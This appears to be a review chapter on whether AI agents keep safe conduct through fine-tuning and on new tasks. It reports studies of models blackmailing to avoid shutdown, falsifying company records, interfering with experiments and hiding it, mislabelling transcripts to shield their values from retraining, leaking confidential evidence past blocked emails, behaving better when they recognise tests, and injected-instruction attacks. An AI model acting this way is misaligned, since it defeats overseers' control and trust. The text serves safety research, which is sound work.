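An agent fine-tuned on transcripts in which every action succeeds may learn to ignore tool outputs. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model on simple map searches and calculations, then changed a tool so that it returned a notice that it was obsolete, with the name of a replacement. The model often treated this notice as a success, invented a result and carried on. It acted almost as if it received no feedback, probably because the tool outputs in its training data had always confirmed that the previous action worked.

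Their remedy, perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, uses disturbed transcripts for 30 per cent of the training data. In some, the agent receives an unexpected reply and then takes a corrective action. In others, an error makes the task impossible and the agent declines to continue. The researchers also rename tools and reword their descriptions so that the model has to read them.

After 800 training steps on clean transcripts, the model's accuracy was 45 points below its normal level when a tool named a replacement. With disturbed transcripts, the gap was 5 points. The model refused 0.2 per cent of impossible tasks after training on clean transcripts and 99.6 per cent after training on disturbed ones. It had refused 12.2 per cent before any fine-tuning, so training on clean transcripts made it worse at refusing impossible tasks.

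The method resembles noise injection in control, where small pushes make the demonstrator show how to correct for them. A smooth steering policy can apply what it learns from one push to others of similar size, but tool replies have no comparable measure of distance. An engineer therefore has to choose which kinds of disturbance to include, and practice with one kind may not help with another. When Lv and colleagues trained a model only on unexpected replies, it still refused just 1.7 per cent of impossible tasks. Training only on fatal errors raised refusals to 99.2 per cent but left accuracy 36.5 points below normal when a tool's reply named a replacement.

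These disturbances come from the tools, while noise injection can imitate the learner's own errors. Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on conversations that contained artificial mistakes. After misleading context, these models performed 43 to 60 per cent better than models trained without such mistakes.

Lv and colleagues mainly measured task success, but two of their tests come close to measuring safety. One tested whether agents refuse impossible tasks, which keeps them from inventing results. The other kept a familiar tool's name but changed its description to forbid using it. On this second test, accuracy fell 50 points below normal for agents trained on clean transcripts, but only 4 points for agents trained on disturbed ones. A full safety test would use tools that can do real damage and count how often the agent calls them against instructions.

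### Counting violations instead of solved tasks

The SWE-bench scores count solved problems, so they could rise even if an agent also deleted more files it should have kept. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that when tasks put GPT-4o under high pressure, the share of goals it achieved rose from 61 to 69 per cent, while the share of its behaviour that followed the safety rules fell from 71 to 55 per cent.

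*SafetyDrift* (2026) measures violations over complete runs. In one of its examples, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider. Each action could be acceptable alone, but together they leak data. The paper uses 357 runs on 40 tasks to estimate how likely a run is to reach a violation from each level of risk. In communication tasks, an agent at even a mild risk level had an 85 per cent chance of a violation within five steps. In technical tasks, the chance stayed below 5 per cent from every level. A limit based only on the number of steps would not account for this difference.

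A refusal early in a run doesn't guarantee safety later either. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that refused a malicious request in words but later inspected files or changed the system, because their refusal did not end the run. Transcripts that stop at the refusal contain no later turns, so they may not teach an agent to stick to it.

These papers measure safety but do not compare ways of training an imitator. Lauffer and colleagues and Li and colleagues compare training methods, but they report solved problems and types of failure, not harmful actions. A direct test would let each learner act alone on tasks where it could cause harm, and count the runs with at least one violation. This would take far more runs than there are problems in SWE-bench. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 1 to 0.5 per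 cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the test would need about 4,700 independent runs per learner.

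## Does harmless task data preserve the safeguards an agent already has?

A language agent usually starts as a chat model that refuses many harmful requests. A developer then fine-tunes it on transcripts of ordinary tasks. Nobody in these transcripts asks for anything harmful, so the demonstrator never refuses. An agent can therefore match every transcript and still stop refusing harmful requests, such as a request to delete a server's user accounts.

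Qi and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning on benign data can weaken a chat model's safety training, though less than adversarial data does.

### Agents that complete more harmful tasks

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the same happens to agents. They fine-tuned three open models on benign web-navigation transcripts and, separately, on benign coding transcripts. They also fine-tuned two closed models on the coding transcripts. They gave each web agent 63 harmful tasks on imitation websites, such as buying illegal goods or posting abuse, and each coding agent 2,085 requests to run risky code, such as deleting system files. To measure ordinary ability, they used 165 harmless web tasks and 124 simulated household tasks that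 an agent solves by writing code. The table shows the results before and after fine-tuning.

| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4% | 23.8 → 61.9% | 31.8 → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5 → 17.0% | 27.0 → 54.0% | 3.2 → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3% | 14.3 → 57.1% | 3.2 → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8 → 71.8% | 43.4 → 66.1% | 15.2 → 2.6% |
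| GLM-4-9B, code | 22.6 → 72.6% | 63.3 → 72.4% | 13.7 → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70.2 → 85.5% | 58.3 → 86.0% | 6.0 → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1 → 70.2% | 30.1 → 42.0% | 40.1 → 37.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50.8 → 83.9% | 50.2 → 77.8% | 19.9 → 3.2% |

All eight agents completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but fewer refusals explain only part of the increase. The original models had also appeared safe partly because they lacked the skill to complete some of the tasks. The Llama web agent had refused only 20 of the 63 tasks before fine-tuning but completed 24 more afterwards, so it must have previously tried and failed at least four of the tasks it newly completed. The Qwen web agent completed four times as many harmful tasks after fine-tuning, even though it refused slightly more often.

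*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar result. Its agents refined a bank of reusable skills using only feedback from benign tasks. Their performance on benign tasks rose by 9.6 percentage points on average, but they also carried out more violations when given harmful requests.

The table's exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the changes. In another experiment in the same paper, the fine-tuned Llama web agent completed 76.2 per cent of the harmful tasks and refused none. The web agents' instructions also told them to try their best not to reject the user's demands, which may have kept refusals low.

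### Safety training that persisted

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected a similar loss but found a much smaller one. The experiments used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user with an almost full disk asks the agent to delete files and free as much space as possible. The agent shouldn't refuse, but it should find out which files matter before deleting anything.

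The four models that Plaut chose did badly on safety from the start. They usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information, and one guessed a patient's new medication dose. The models had little safe behaviour to lose, so Plaut trained them first on safety and then on helpfulness. Both stages used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of runs. It makes the better-scored run more likely relative to the other, while limiting how much the model changes.

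The table shows scores on tasks held out from training, averaged over the four models and two evaluators, for the setting that allowed larger changes.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None by Plaut | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |

Plaut measured how much of the gain from safety training survived. Writing S for safety training and H for helpfulness training,

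$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S, H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}.$$

About 84 per cent of the safety gain remained after the later helpfulness training, calculated as (2.24 − 1.48)/(2.39 − 1.48). On this measure, 100 per cent means that the later training removed none of the gain, and 0 means that the agent ended up no safer than one trained only on helpfulness. The average was also 84 per cent in the setting that allowed smaller changes, and estimates for individual models ranged from 64 to 105 per cent.

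However, the helpfulness training barely made the models more helpful. On its own, it left their average score unchanged, and after safety training it recovered only 0.14 of the 0.74 points lost. Plaut acknowledges that this ineffectiveness could explain the persistence.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. After supervised fine-tuning that included safety examples, the agent avoided a harmful outcome in 66.3 per cent of safety tests. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks then raised its success rate on such tasks from 49.7 to 54.2 per cent, while harm avoidance fell only to 64.3 per cent.

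These results need not conflict with those of Hahm and colleagues. Plaut's models learned from comparisons between runs whose safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated, so preferring the more helpful run didn't systematically discourage caution. Copying completed tasks, by contrast, gives an agent only examples of going ahead. The requests also differed. An agent doing legitimate work can practise checking before it deletes, but it can practise refusing harmful requests only if it receives some. Plaut also did the safety training on tasks similar to the test tasks, whereas Hahm and colleagues relied on the safety training already done by the models' developers.

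Preference optimisation alone probably doesn't explain the difference. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared ways of teaching a model a new task and found that the model forgot more the further its outputs moved from the original model's. Supervised fine-tuning and a preference method with a fixed dataset both moved the outputs further than reinforcement learning did for the same performance.

### Why refusals disappear

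Training on harmless tasks can damage an agent's refusals because a neural network uses the same weights to perform tasks and to refuse requests. An update that fits the task examples can therefore also change how the model responds to harmful requests. The training loss doesn't prevent this because the transcripts contain no harmful requests.

Some harmless data sets also damage safeguards much more than others. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, gave Llama 2 7B safety training and then fine-tuned copies on different tasks. Harmful requests succeeded 66.0 per cent of the time after training on mathematics, 46.4 per cent after programming and 6.2 per cent after classifying film reviews. None of these data sets was meant to teach refusals, so a lack of refusal examples can't explain the differences. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other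 proposed causes, including similarity between the task data and the original safety data.

A more specific explanation is that fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of a response. Before fine-tuning, every refusal by Hahm and colleagues' Llama web agent began with "I cannot". In transcripts of ordinary web tasks, each response begins with a step towards completing the task. Training on these transcripts makes the agent more likely to start this way whatever the user asks, and the rest of the response tends to follow from how it starts. Hahm and colleagues found this shift in the probabilities of the first three tokens.

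Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, traced a similar change inside chat models. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 benign examples, and the share of harmful requests it answered unsafely rose from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent. They also took a version of the model with extra safety training and measured how strongly each layer favoured words that begin a refusal over words that begin a compliant answer. After benign fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance grew more. Replacing the last layer's activations at the start of the response with those from the model before fine-tuning restored 97 per cent of the lost preference for refusing.

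Alssum and colleagues attribute the loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task overwrites what a network learned earlier. If this means the model no longer recognises harmful requests, the evidence is against it, at least for short training runs. Guo and colleagues' models began answering harmful requests after training on 100 benign examples, but ten safety examples were enough to bring the number they answered back to zero. Hahm and colleagues also found that their agents' internal activity still distinguished phrases such as "hacking tools" from harmless ones, though the signal had turned negative by the start of the response.

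Longer training can do broader damage. After 5,000 benign examples, Llama's score on a four-option general-knowledge test fell from 68.6 to 28.0 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The change in early tokens therefore best explains the rapid loss of refusals, while wider forgetting becomes important when training changes the model a great deal.

### Mixing in safety examples

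Developers can include refusals in the fine-tuning data, so that the training loss rises if the model stops refusing. Alssum and colleagues tested several forms of this method. One of the most reliable stores safety examples with the original model's predictions and penalises the new model for departing from those predictions. With 250 such examples alongside 5,000 mathematics examples, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 66.0 to 0.5 per cent, and the share of mathematics problems solved fell from 24.8 to 22.0 per cent.

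The model can also become too cautious. Alssum and colleagues measured this after adding some harmful examples to the mathematics data. The model trained with stored safety examples refused 14.4 per cent of harmless prompts that only looked dangerous, compared with 1.3 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also found that adding too many safety examples made models reject harmless queries.

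For agents, the safety examples can be transcripts of complete tasks. *AgentAlign* (2025) mixed refusals of harmful requests with benign tool-use transcripts. The three models trained on this mix refused 80 to 89 per cent of harmful requests and 3 to 13 per cent of benign ones.

Kang and colleagues compared two kinds of safety transcript. In 460 transcripts, the demonstrator avoided a hazard, such as a fake website, and still completed the task. In another 81, it refused because the request was harmful or there was no safe way to continue. They combined these with 2,199 transcripts of ordinary tasks and kept the number of training steps the same.

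| Transcripts used | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful outcome avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and avoided hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| Extra refusals in place of avoided hazards | 43.2% | 66.7% |

The 81 refusals produced most of the gain in safety. Replacing examples of avoided hazards with more refusals left safety about the same but reduced task success by 6.5 points, so the agent needs examples of working around a danger as well as examples of stopping. A run also counts as safe if the agent fails to complete the harmful action, so the safety score doesn't measure how often the agent recognised the danger. Before training on these transcripts, the model avoided harm in only 5 per cent of tests, so the transcripts mostly added safeguards rather than preserving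 existing ones.

### Limiting how much the model changes

A developer without safety examples can try to keep the fine-tuned model close to the original. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that safety scores fell as models moved further from their starting point during mathematics training, though they fell less for larger models.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to restrict the changes. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, Llama answered only 2.4 per cent of harmful requests unsafely after LoRA training on 100 benign examples, and it kept almost all its general knowledge. After training on 5,000 examples, it answered 44.8 per cent unsafely. Alssum and colleagues also used LoRA in the mathematics training after which 66.0 per cent of harmful requests succeeded,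 so LoRA alone can't be relied on to preserve safeguards.

Stronger restrictions can interfere with learning the task. Alssum and colleagues penalised changes to the weights that mattered most for safety. After mathematics training, harmful requests still succeeded 44.8 per cent of the time, and in the programming experiment the share of problems solved fell from 20.7 to 8.5 per cent. Penalising changes in the network's internal response to the task data worked better. Harmful requests succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time after mathematics training, and the share of programming problems solved fell only slightly, to 20.4 per cent. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) proposes restricting the model's predictions only for safety-related tokens, which leaves it freer to learn the task.

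*RL's Razor* suggests that training on the model's own outputs may also limit how much the model changes. But *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied the source of the outputs and the learning rate separately, and found that the learning rate determined how much the model forgot. A smaller learning rate is easy to try, though the model can take longer to learn the new task.

### Adding a prefix to each response

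If an agent's first tokens decide whether it refuses, a developer can make it refuse by writing those tokens for it. When Hahm and colleagues began every response of the fine-tuned Llama web agent with "I can't", it refused all the harmful tasks. But its success rate on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4 to 10.3 per cent, because it refused many of those too.

They then developed Prefix Injection Guard, which uses another language model to propose longer prefixes and selects the one that best balances refusing harmful tasks with completing harmless ones. A typical prefix commits the agent to helping with constructive tasks and refusing harmful ones. On average, refusals rose by 68 percentage points for web agents and 45 for coding agents, while success on ordinary tasks fell by about 2 points. But the Llama coding agent still refused only 35.6 per cent of harmful tasks. The researchers chose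 the prefixes using a few harmful tasks from the same benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller for other kinds of harm.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that developers shouldn't try to secure an agent's actions by training it to refuse. Whether an action is harmful depends on what the user has authorised, which the text available to the model may not show. The paper also argues that refusal training damages agents' ability to complete multi-step tasks. Such damage isn't inevitable, since Kang and colleagues' agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with the safety transcripts as without them. But the objection about authority applies to the disk agent, because a request to delete old backups may be harmless from their owner but disastrous from someone else using the same words. The paper therefore recommends giving agents only the permissions they need and enforcing those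 limits outside the model.

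## Does safe conduct shown on some tasks carry over to new ones?

A developer can demonstrate safe conduct on only some of the tasks that users will later give an agent. The disk agent's transcripts may show an engineer checking each folder before she deletes it, but a user might ask the agent to merge two customer databases. The agent could know how to merge them and still overwrite records without checking them first.

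Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety transfers less well than skill in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* They compared imitators of two demonstrators, one that did the tasks safely and one that did the same tasks while ignoring safety. They measured how far each imitator's actions differed from its demonstrator's, on training tasks and on new ones. They didn't compare rewards, because safety requirements change how much reward a policy can earn. Both imitators copied about equally well on the training tasks, but the imitator of the safe demonstrator copied much less accurately on new ones. Slutzky and colleagues argue that better training methods alone may not fix this, because the way to do a task depends on the task in a more complicated way when it has to be done safely.

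### How safety complicates the link between task and action

Their theory uses a linear system with state x, action u and disturbance w:

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Dw_t.$$

The reward at each step is −xᵀQx − uᵀRu, so it falls as the state x moves further from zero and as the correction u gets larger. The matrix Q defines the task by setting the penalty for each kind of deviation. The demonstrator that ignores safety uses the controller with the best average reward under random disturbances. The safe demonstrator uses the controller with the best reward under the worst disturbance of limited total size. Both controllers have the form u = K(Q)x, so an imitator has to learn how K depends on Q.

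A one-dimensional example, which isn't in the paper, shows why this is harder for the safe controller. Suppose a deviation halves at each step on its own and the policy removes a further share k of it, so that

$$x_{t+1} = (0.5 - k)\,x_t + w_t.$$

Each step incurs a penalty of qx² + (kx)², where q specifies the task. The worst disturbance is a long, steady push w, which holds the deviation x at w/(0.5 + k). The penalty per step is then w²(q + k²)/(0.5 + k)². The k that minimizes this penalty is 2q for q up to 0.25, and stays at 0.5 for larger q. Under random disturbances, the best k rises much more slowly with q.

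| Task q | Best k for random disturbances | Best k for the worst disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Suppose an imitator copies its demonstrator perfectly at q = 0 and q = 1 and interpolates k linearly between them. At q = 0.25, its value of k is off by 0.05 if the demonstrator ignored safety and by 0.375 if the demonstrator was safe.

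Slutzky and colleagues prove a more general version. Let Lip(K) be the Lipschitz constant of K as a function of the task Q, so a larger value means a controller that is more sensitive to the task. Under conditions on the system's matrices, including that deviations fade quickly enough on their own,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)}\;\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

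Here ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The number α, at most 1, measures how closely the direction in which deviations fade most slowly lines up with the directions in which actions have the most effect and are penalized least. For ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and α = 0.9, the safe controller is at least 4.9 times as sensitive to the task if ‖A‖ is 0.05. If ‖A‖ is 0.3, this lower bound falls to 0.8, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe controller is more sensitive. In simulations, the safe controller was consistently more sensitive, even in systems that didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

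High sensitivity usually makes a rule harder to learn, but not always. For example, an agent that must warn its user about any phone number without exactly ten digits has to act differently when a single digit is missing, yet the rule is easy for a learner that counts digits. The difficulty therefore depends on how the learner represents the task. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations that simplify the link between a task and its safe execution, but they did not test this or any other remedy.

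### Skill and safety on new tasks

The experiments covered linear systems, a simulated quadcopter and a language agent. In the first linear experiment, a neural network received the exact controller for each of 64,000 training tasks, so a shortage of data on any one task couldn't explain its errors on new ones. In the second, it learned from sampled actions on 800 tasks. The quadcopter had to fly to a given point, and the safe demonstrator avoided 25 forbidden cubes that the other demonstrator ignored. The imitators trained on 30 target points and were tested on 10 new ones.

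The table gives the squared error as a percentage of the squared size of the demonstrator's output. For the language agent, it gives the percentage of actions that did not match exactly.

| Experiment | Demonstrator | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, exact controllers | Safe | 0.01% | 12.7% |
| | Ignores safety | 0.13% | 0.14% |
| Linear, sampled actions | Safe | 0.02% | 40.2% |
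| | Ignores safety | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Quadcopter | Safe | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| | Ignores safety | 0.004% | 0.23% |
| Language agent | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| | Ignores safety | 15.8% | 16.9% |

The language agent entered and updated customer records in a web application. Its demonstrator was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In the safe version, GPT-5.2's instructions contained seven rules, such as notifying the user before saving personal data and warning the user immediately before entering a phone number of the wrong length or a due date earlier than the start date. In the other version, it received only the task. Wherever a field could hold an invalid value, the researchers put one in with probability 0.4.

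They kept 30 kinds of task on which both versions succeeded in all nine runs, which gave 270 runs from each version. They chose 24 kinds for training and six for testing. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on seven of the nine runs of each training task, and used the other two to measure its error on familiar kinds of task. The learner never saw the seven rules, so it had to infer them from the safe demonstrator's actions.

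On new tasks, the error of the imitator that learned without safety rose by only 1.2 percentage points, so its skill at entering records transferred well. The error of the safe demonstrator's imitator rose by 9.5 points. The safe demonstrator had taken about 14 per cent more actions, presumably mostly to send warnings and notices. If both imitators made equally many mistakes on ordinary actions, the safe demonstrator's imitator failed to match about a fifth of the extra actions on familiar tasks and about nine in ten on new ones. This rough estimate suggests that almost all of the lost accuracy could be in the safety steps.

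The score counts a timely warning as a mistake if its wording differs from the demonstrator's by a single character, so it does not show that the imitator left out nine warnings in ten. Wording is probably also harder to match on an unfamiliar task. The benchmark has programs that check complete runs for rule violations, but the researchers report only mismatches for the imitators. The quadcopter results have a similar limit, because they compare rotor commands along the demonstrator's path and do not count flights into forbidden cubes.

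### Demonstrating the reasons as well as the refusal

Anthropic researchers measured misconduct directly when they tried to stop their model Claude 4 from blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, which it sometimes did in fictional scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to gaps in the model's safety training, which consisted mostly of chats without tools. They think that when the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on expectations from its original training text, which includes many stories about badly behaved AIs.

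Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of transcripts and tested it on scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Most of the training sets used artificial scenarios similar to the tests, in which the assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers kept only transcripts in which the assistant declined the unethical option.

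| Transcripts added to training | Amount of text | Misconduct in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Assistant declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Assistant declines and discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 transcripts of the right decision barely helped, even though they closely resembled the tests. To obtain transcripts with reasons, the researchers added instructions when generating the responses, then removed the instructions before training. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about uncertainty, and leave final decisions to humans. These responses explained why the misdeed was wrong, while many of the ordinary ones ignored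 it. The results were similar when every set had 8,000 transcripts.

In the advice transcripts, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defences to act more often without human approval. The assistant declines to recommend a number and suggests ways to speed up approval while keeping humans in charge of the most consequential actions. These transcripts are much less like the tests than scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, yet training on them achieved the same result with 28 times less text.

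Kutasov and colleagues left out one step of the process at a time to see which mattered. Skipping the step in which Claude revised users' questions to make them more realistic raised misconduct only to 2 per cent, within the margin of error. Misconduct was 19 per cent, almost as high as with no extra training, when they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant section of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because rewriting may also change what an answer recommends.

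Training on scenarios resembling the tests also made the tests less informative. It reduced misconduct on the tests but did not improve the model's results in held-out automated audits, which cover a much wider range of misconduct. The model trained on advice had the least misconduct overall in an older version of the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never committed blackmail in the tests. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on such scenarios. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have overestimated Sonnet 4.5's safety.

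More varied training situations also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more complex instructions to a set of harmful chat requests used in reinforcement learning. The requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful for answering them, but misconduct in the agent tests still fell somewhat faster during training.

### Changing what the demonstrations teach

Demonstrations can fit more than one rule, and a learner's earlier training may determine which one it adopts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using conversations in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from valuing affordability or from valuing American culture.

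The researchers wrote two model specifications, documents that describe how a model should behave. One attributed the cheese preferences to affordability and the other to pro-American values. They then trained two copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, each on artificial texts about one specification and then on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability specification preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The other copy agreed more often with pro-American positions on politics and culture. Both learned their values better from the texts and conversations together than from the texts alone.

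Bayes' rule gives a simplified picture of how this works. For two possible rules, r₁ and r₂, and a set of demonstrations,

$$\frac{P(r_1\mid \text{demonstrations})}{P(r_2\mid \text{demonstrations})} = \frac{P(\text{demonstrations}\mid r_1)}{P(\text{demonstrations}\mid r_2)}\times\frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)}.$$

If both rules predict the demonstrations equally well, the first factor on the right is 1, so the odds stay at P(r₁)/P(r₂) however many demonstrations there are. Texts read before the demonstrations can change those starting odds. A neural network doesn't literally calculate this, so the formula is only an analogy.

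Li and colleagues also tested the method on agents that could leak company data or endanger an employee to avoid replacement. The specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The demonstrations were single answers in ordinary chats, while the tests were long tasks involving tools. For comparison, the researchers trained other models without the preparatory texts, using demonstrations that included written reasoning.

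| Model | Before this training | Demonstrations with reasoning | Preparatory texts and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The percentages are average rates of misconduct. Neither the texts nor the demonstrations alone came close to the combined result. With the texts, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same level of safety. But at the largest amounts of data, Qwen3-32B did about as well with reasoning demonstrations alone, with misconduct near zero either way. In terms of Bayes' rule, each demonstration with reasoning may slightly favour the intended rule, so enough of them could make up for poor starting odds.

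The content of the specification also mattered. Li and colleagues compared a bare list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that split them into many detailed sub-rules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful action in 20 per cent of cases after training on the bare list, compared with 12 per cent after training with sub-rules and 2 per cent with explanations.

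The preparatory texts supply information that the demonstrations lack, but they don't by themselves make a demonstrator's safety carry over to new tasks. They would work equally well for a developer whose specification was careless or malicious.

### Learning from repaired failures

A developer can also collect demonstrations for situations that the agent currently handles wrongly. Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, do this without a stronger demonstrator. They let an agent attempt a set of tasks and use automatic checks to find its failures. For each failure, they give the same model the task, its failed run and the check results, and have it write eight possible repairs. They then test each repair from the original starting point where the task allows it.

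A repair has to complete enough of any legitimate task, avoid needless refusals and use the tools correctly. The researchers then discard any passing repair if another does at least as well on every measure, including security, and better on at least one. They fine-tune the model on a selection of the rest, refine it with reinforcement learning, and repeat the process with the model's new failures.

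After two rounds, Qwen3-8B behaved more safely on held-out tasks from two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent reads while doing a legitimate task. The agent followed these instructions in 54.0 per cent of cases, down from 81.2 per cent, and completed the user's task in 39.2 per cent, up from 13.2 per cent. In AgentHarm, which contains harmful requests, it complied with 12.5 per cent, down from 71.9 per cent. Its needless refusals also fell slightly, so it did not become safer by refusing everything.

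The checks were important because many of the model's own repairs were unsafe or incomplete. Harmful compliance fell only to 28.1 per cent when the repairs were not retested. Training on the selected repairs without reinforcement learning lowered it to 17.2 per cent, so imitating the repairs accounts for most of the improvement.

These gains show that safe conduct can carry over to new tasks, but those tasks came from the same two benchmarks and involved the same kinds of danger. The method can also repair only the failures its checks are designed to detect, so it offers little protection against a new kind of misconduct. After training, a hidden instruction still succeeded more than half the time.

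### What later models still get wrong

Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used their methods, committed no misconduct in the original tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then searched for other failures in models from several developers, including Opus 4.5 and its successors. They wrote fictional scenarios, used another model to play the people in them and revised the scenarios until they found a serious failure. The resulting rates don't show how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use, and they can't be used to rank the models fairly.

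In one scenario, a company founder has paid himself $35,000 and wants help hiding it from investors. GPT-5.5 altered company records in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20, and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In another scenario, agents object to an experiment on an AI system. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Opus 4.8 interfered in five runs but told the team each time.

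The Claude models did worst when they had to judge another model's conduct. Lynch and colleagues gave them 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction to help with mass surveillance or to cause distress in AI systems. The models had to say whether Sonnet had followed its instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave this way, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 per cent of cases. The figure was 3.3 per cent when it was told that developers would use transcripts with the other label instead.

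Some judges wrote that they were protecting behaviour they considered right. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Opus 4.8's rate of wrong labels to 6.7 per cent. When Lynch and colleagues kept the original definition but let judges decline, Opus 4.8 still gave a wrong label in 16.7 per cent of cases. Other developers' models made this mistake less often, but the researchers had chosen transcripts that involved values Claude models tend to hold strongly.

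In another scenario, Opus 4.5 believed its developer was publishing a misleading safety result. Managers told it to drop the matter, and the system blocked its emails to outsiders. It then gave confidential evidence to a hesitant employee and drafted a message for her to post to researchers at other companies.

In both cases the models gave ethical reasons for what they did, so teaching a model to reason about ethics does not by itself limit how it may act on its conclusions. A model could follow a principle such as "don't assist surveillance" by declining to label a transcript or by falsifying the label. Lynch and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without ethical reasoning, so their results don't show that this training caused the failures.

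A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of this recognition, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7 per cent.

### Ambiguous demonstrations or too little variety?

Safe conduct often fails to carry over to new tasks, and there are two explanations. One is that the demonstrations are ambiguous, so the learner can match them all while following the wrong rule. The other is that the demonstrations cover too few situations, and that a learner that had seen more situations would behave safely in new ones too.

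The explanations overlap because the right kind of variety removes ambiguity. If the cheese conversations had included an expensive American cheese and a cheap French one, they could have shown whether the assistant was responding to price or origin. Adding fifty more cheap American cheeses would have made the data more varied but no less ambiguous. In the customer-records study, a learner might learn to warn about phone numbers whenever it creates a new account. Two runs on the same form, one with a valid number and one with an invalid number, would correct this more reliably than adding more kinds of customer record.

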